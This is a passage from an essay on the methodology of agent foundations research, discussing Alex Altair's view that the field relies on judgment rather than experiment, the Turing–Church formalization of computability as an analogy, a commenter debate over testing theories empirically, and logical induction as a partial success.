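Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* gives a reason to expect that this kind of judgment will remain central. Mathematicians can study any axioms they find interesting, but Altair wants to understand agents, which are something real. He doesn't expect experiments to help much, because powerful agents don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for the purpose, and he thinks current AI models don't display what he is trying to understand. He believes researchers already have enough information about agents but don't understand it. He reads mathematics, thinks, and tries to state and prove theorems, and he uses his beliefs about eventual applications to decide which mathematics to pursue.

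On this account, a prover could help with only part of Altair's work. But the theory of computation, his favourite comparison, shows how an informal question can become a formal one. Before 1936, a mathematician could have recognised a mechanical method for deciding whether any given logical formula is valid, but could not have proved that none exists, because "mechanical method" had no precise definition. Alan Turing defined it by describing a simple machine, then proved that no such machine could decide validity. Altair doubts that Turing needed any experiments for this.

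Alonzo Church proposed a definition of computability before Turing did, and although the two definitions are quite different, they pick out exactly the same functions. This equivalence is a theorem that a modern prover could check, though the definitions themselves are not theorems. It persuaded many people that the definitions had captured the right idea. Such agreement is strong evidence because it would be a surprising coincidence if both definitions were arbitrary. Nothing comparable has happened yet with counterfactuals or corrigibility.

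One commenter on the essay argues that computation may be close to unique in how neatly people could formalize it, that we remember it because it worked, and that most elegant mathematics never describes anything in the real world. The commenter also thinks researchers should test their theories on people and present-day AI models, which both behave like agents in some respects but not others. Another reader replies that some ideas, including Galileo's relativity and Turing machines, began mainly as thought experiments, and that most experiments also lead nowhere. The first commenter answers that the successful theories survived because scientists later checked them against observations.

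Altair and the commenter are partly talking about different kinds of question. Altair is right that Turing could find a definition and prove theorems without experiments, but somebody still had to find out whether the theorems described useful machines. Likewise, no proof can show how closely an AI model resembles an idealized agent. The commenter's point about selection is harder to answer, because we can't tell from one famous success how often such attempts succeed.

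Logical uncertainty is a second case, this time from agent foundations itself. In 2016, the logical induction criterion formalized much of what people had wanted from a reasoner that is uncertain about mathematics. Demski and Garrabrant still call it an early attempt, and it left the question of counterfactuals open. But it made that question more precise, because Garrabrant could then describe how an agent using a logical inductor comes to undervalue the actions it never takes.
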